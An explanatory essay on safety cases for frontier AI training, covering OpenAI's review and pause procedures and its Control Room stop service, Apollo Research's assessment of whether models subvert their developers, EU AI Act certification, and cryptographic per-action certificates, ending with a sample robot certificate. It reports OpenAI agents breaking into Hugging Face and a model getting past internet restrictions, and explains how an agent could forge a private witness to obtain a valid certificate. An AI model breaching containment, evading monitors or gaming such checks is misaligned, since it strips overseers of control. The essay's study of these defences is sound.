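OpenAI turned to safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face and another of its models got past restrictions on internet access. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

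*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The safety documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone other than its author then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. The documentation then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a newly found security vulnerability, might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

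The dissent in effect lists defeaters that must be answered, and the plan to pause specifies what happens when one is found later. Both are sound practice. The supporting evidence is empirical and comes from people and AI agents reviewing the training data, red teams attacking the sandboxes, and monitors checking for known kinds of misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that has passed them still needs a separate argument before anyone deploys it.

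In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that fully implementing the guidelines would be a great improvement. But he doubted that all the measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worried that they rely on listing risks. A list of risks has the same weakness as a model's list of variables, because nobody gathers evidence about a harm that isn't on it. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. A blocked attempt shows that the sandbox worked, but it is also evidence against the claim that the model is aligned, so counting it would give developers more evidence about the model itself.

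OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Each vulnerability is a defeater for the claim that the sandbox contains the models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described teams of its strongest models that continually try to reach the internet from inside, and a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. A formal proof could help most with containment. Engineers could prove that a firewall passes no message from the training cluster to the internet, but they would then need evidence that every connection runs through that firewall.

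A safety case has little effect if work continues after the case fails. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Each job gets an identification number from a central service called Control Room. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. The job stops receiving output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and if Control Room is unavailable, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI can therefore withdraw permission quickly, although a fast agent can do a lot in 35 seconds. Control Room can enforce the link between a job and its safety case, but people have to judge whether the case is good.

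OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess over four months:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Models show no subversion even in demanding tests or when red teams try to provoke it.
- When OpenAI has used its models internally, none of them has tried to subvert those intentions.
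- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving traces in its reasoning, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence that it never tried. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how these removals limit what a reader can check.

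### Certification under the EU AI Act

A company's own safety case has no legal force, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, is put on the market. Providers must also manage risks, keep detailed technical documentation and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, providers assess their own systems. In other cases, including some biometric systems, an independent organisation called a notified body examines the system and issues a certificate.

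The Act gives formal proof no special role. It requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has fixed in advance, and the documentation must include signed test reports. A provider could add a Lean proof to the file, which might help convince an assessor, but would still have to run the tests. A certificate from a notified body expires after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the body can suspend or withdraw it earlier. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. These rules allow for certificates becoming outdated, but four years is a long time for a system whose underlying model may change every few months.

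The high-risk duties do not apply yet. As *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### Cryptographic certificates of validity

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes certificates for single actions, whereas an official certificate covers a type of product for years. Before an AI agent deletes a file or approves an invoice, it would have to supply a short cryptographic proof that the action satisfies a formal policy. Unlike an ordinary digital signature, which shows who sent a request, the proof would show that the request complies with the policy, and the recipient would not have to trust the agent or repeat its calculations.

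The method turns a logical formula into a polynomial that equals 0 if the formula is true and is positive if it is false. An equation t = t′ becomes (t − t′)². Two conditions joined by "and" become a sum, which is 0 only if both parts are 0, since neither can be negative. Two conditions joined by "or" become a product, which is 0 if either factor is 0.

Suppose Anna has user number 7, and her agent may delete a file if its owner number o is 7 and its folder number f is 3 or 5. The policy becomes

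(o − 7)² + (f − 3)²(f − 5)² = 0

For Anna's own file in folder 5, the left side is 0 + 0 = 0. It is 4 for a colleague's file with o = 9 in the same folder and 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 for Anna's file in folder 4, so the agent cannot produce a valid proof for either of those files.

Longer calculations need a record of their steps. To certify that 2² = 4, Gabbay uses a table whose columns contain 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4. Each column after the first points to the one it builds on. A table with only the last column fails, even though its answer is correct, because it lacks the steps that justify that answer.

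A cryptographic system then compresses all this into a proof π of the statement

∃w R(pub, w) = 0

Here R is the polynomial relation for the policy and the proposed action, pub is the data the recipient can see, and w is data that can stay private. The certificate consists of π, the action, pub, and entries that identify the policy and the proof system's settings. The recipient checks π and rejects the action if the check fails. The guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions and allows a small probability that a false statement passes.

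Gabbay states that such a certificate shows only that someone satisfied the formal condition. It does not show that the policy was wise, that the program translating it into polynomials has no bugs, or that anyone managed the system's settings properly. Governance has to close the gap between the policy and what people need, because mathematics and cryptography cannot.

The symbol ∃ creates another problem, because the proof shows only that some suitable w exists. If the owner number o is part of w and nothing ties it to the disk, the agent can set o to 7 for any file it likes and obtain a valid certificate. The policy therefore has to link o to a record that the agent cannot alter, such as a listing signed by the file server. Even then, the proof shows only what the server signed. It is a bridge assumption that the file belongs to Anna and still does when the agent deletes it.

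The proposal would be most useful between organisations that do not trust each other. For example, a bank could check a customer's agent without seeing its code or private data. Gabbay is still working on a practical implementation, and the resources needed to produce the proofs have not yet been measured.

### A certificate for the delivery robot

The robot's owners need a document stating what its users may rely on. The version below has six entries, and its figures are invented except for those in the proof.

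1. Statement proved: if assumptions a to e below hold, the robot's speed is zero whenever it reaches an obstacle.
2. Definitions: an obstacle is a fixed object with a hard surface at the height of the sensor. The robot reaches it when the front bumper touches it. The model contains no people, moving doors, ramps or fire exits.
3. Trusted base: Lean's logic, the official Lean kernel, the independent kernel nanoda, and the computers that ran them. Both kernels accepted the proof. The robot's own software is not on this list because the tests for assumption c time the whole chain from sensor to brakes.
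4. Bridge assumptions and their evidence:
   - a. The speed never exceeds 2 m/s. An inspector tested the mechanical governor at full power.
   - b. The brakes slow the robot by at least 1 m/s². They did so on 300 out of 300 stops.
   - c. The brakes act within 0.2 s of a reading of 2.5 m. They did so on 300 out of 300 stops.
   - d. The sensor is right to within 0.1 m. It was on 300 out of 300 comparisons with a tape measure.
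   - e. Obstacles stand still, and the sensor reads more than 2.5 m when the robot sets off towards one. Two people surveyed every corridor on the route.
   - If the trials were independent and typical of normal use, at least one of b, c and d may fail on up to 3 per cent of stops, with at least 85 per cent confidence in that limit. No figure is available for a and e.
5. Conditions of use: dry, level floors on the ground floor of the building where the tests took place, at night while the corridors are closed to people, with a load of at most 20 kg, the heaviest in the tests.
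6. Events that void the certificate: any change to the brakes, wheels, sensor or software; a new floor covering or polish; a brake check below 1 m/s²; any contact with an obstacle while the robot is moving; a reported soundness bug in either kernel, until someone has checked the proof again with a repaired version; or six months without new tests.

A sales brochure might reduce all this to one line:

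> This robot is mathematically proven to be safe.

The brochure uses "proven" for the whole robot, although only the first entry has a proof. It also uses "safe" to mean avoiding one kind of collision, but most readers will take the word to include the safety of people. In the same space, the owners could print "Proven to stop before fixed obstacles if the listed conditions hold", which is fair and directs readers to the list. A night porter who has seen only the current brochure has no reason to keep the robot off a freshly mopped floor.
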